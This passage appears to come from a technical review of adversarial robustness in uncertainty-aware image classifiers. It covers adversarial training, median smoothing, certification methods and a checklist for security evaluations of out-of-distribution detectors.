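Adding attacked images to the training data helped little in the 2020 experiments. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised the distilled ensemble's accuracy from 20.5% to 23.6% but lowered the posterior network's from 13.2% to 12.8%. When the attacker altered familiar images to disguise them as unfamiliar, the detection AUPR rose from 28.9% to 34.0% for the distilled ensemble and fell from 22.4% to 21.0% for the posterior network.

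These results do not directly contradict the 2019 experiment of Malinin and Gales, who trained their network to be uncertain about attacked images. Both groups agree that ordinary training leaves Dirichlet networks vulnerable. The 2019 attacks aimed to change the predicted class, so it is less clear whether training for uncertainty would also protect against attacks on the uncertainty score.

In the version published in 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues again found that adversarial training had only a minor effect, but reported that median smoothing made the models significantly more robust. Median smoothing computes the score on many noisy copies of an input and takes the median. If an attacker changes the input by a distance r, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the original noisy scores, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When r is half of σ, those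 are the 31st and 69th percentiles. This limits how far the score can move, whatever the threshold, but the limits are useful only if familiar and unfamiliar inputs still have different scores after the noise is added.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) combines smoothing with a classifier that rejects uncertain inputs. One guarantee gives a radius within which the classifier keeps its prediction and remains certain, which protects against attacks that raise uncertainty. Another gives a radius within which the classifier either keeps its prediction or rejects the input. On CIFAR-10, allowing rejection increased by up to 20.9% the input change needed to make the classifier accept a wrong prediction.

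Certification is also possible without random noise. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) calculates an upper limit on the network's confidence across all small changes to an unfamiliar input. The method passes a range of possible values through each layer, and the paper trains the network to keep the limit low. The ranges can become much wider than the values the network would produce, which makes the method hard to use on large networks. The guarantee covers confidence, not differential entropy or mutual information. However, for a ten-class network with Dirichlet parameters of at least 1, an upper limit on precision would guarantee a mutual information of at least 3.7 divided by that limit.

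More recent work has done little to settle how the two measures behave under attack. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make certification faster, and the large 2026 comparisons of uncertainty scores did not include attacks.

### What a security evaluation should include

A security evaluation should assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, and should cover at least the following:

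- Attacks on the label, on the score, and on both together. A system may resist a change of class but still accept an unfamiliar input that an attacker has made to look familiar.
- Both directions of error. Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar gets them past the detector, while making familiar inputs look unfamiliar can overwhelm the people who review rejected cases.
- Several measures, including precision. The slope of differential entropy is zero at the flat Dirichlet, so an attack on that score may stall there and make the network look robust. Mutual information and precision still have a slope at that point. Agreement between the measures is weak evidence of safety, however, because a swap of two classes leaves all of them unchanged.
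- Attacks with many steps and several random starts. On a dataset of image regions described by 18 numbers, Kopetzki and colleagues' posterior network detected one-step attacks of radius 1.0 with an AUPR of 99.9%. For attacks with many steps, the AUPR was 42.3%, below the chance level of 50%.
- Scores that are unusually low as well as unusually high. Malinin and Gales suggest flagging both, because some attacks make images look more certain than natural ones. An attacker who knows about this check can aim for a typical score instead, so the evaluation should include that attack too.
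- The cost to ordinary users. The joint success rate should appear next to the share of natural inputs that the system rejects, at the threshold it will really use. If that threshold rejects 5% of natural inputs, a result measured at 25% says little about how many attacks will get through.
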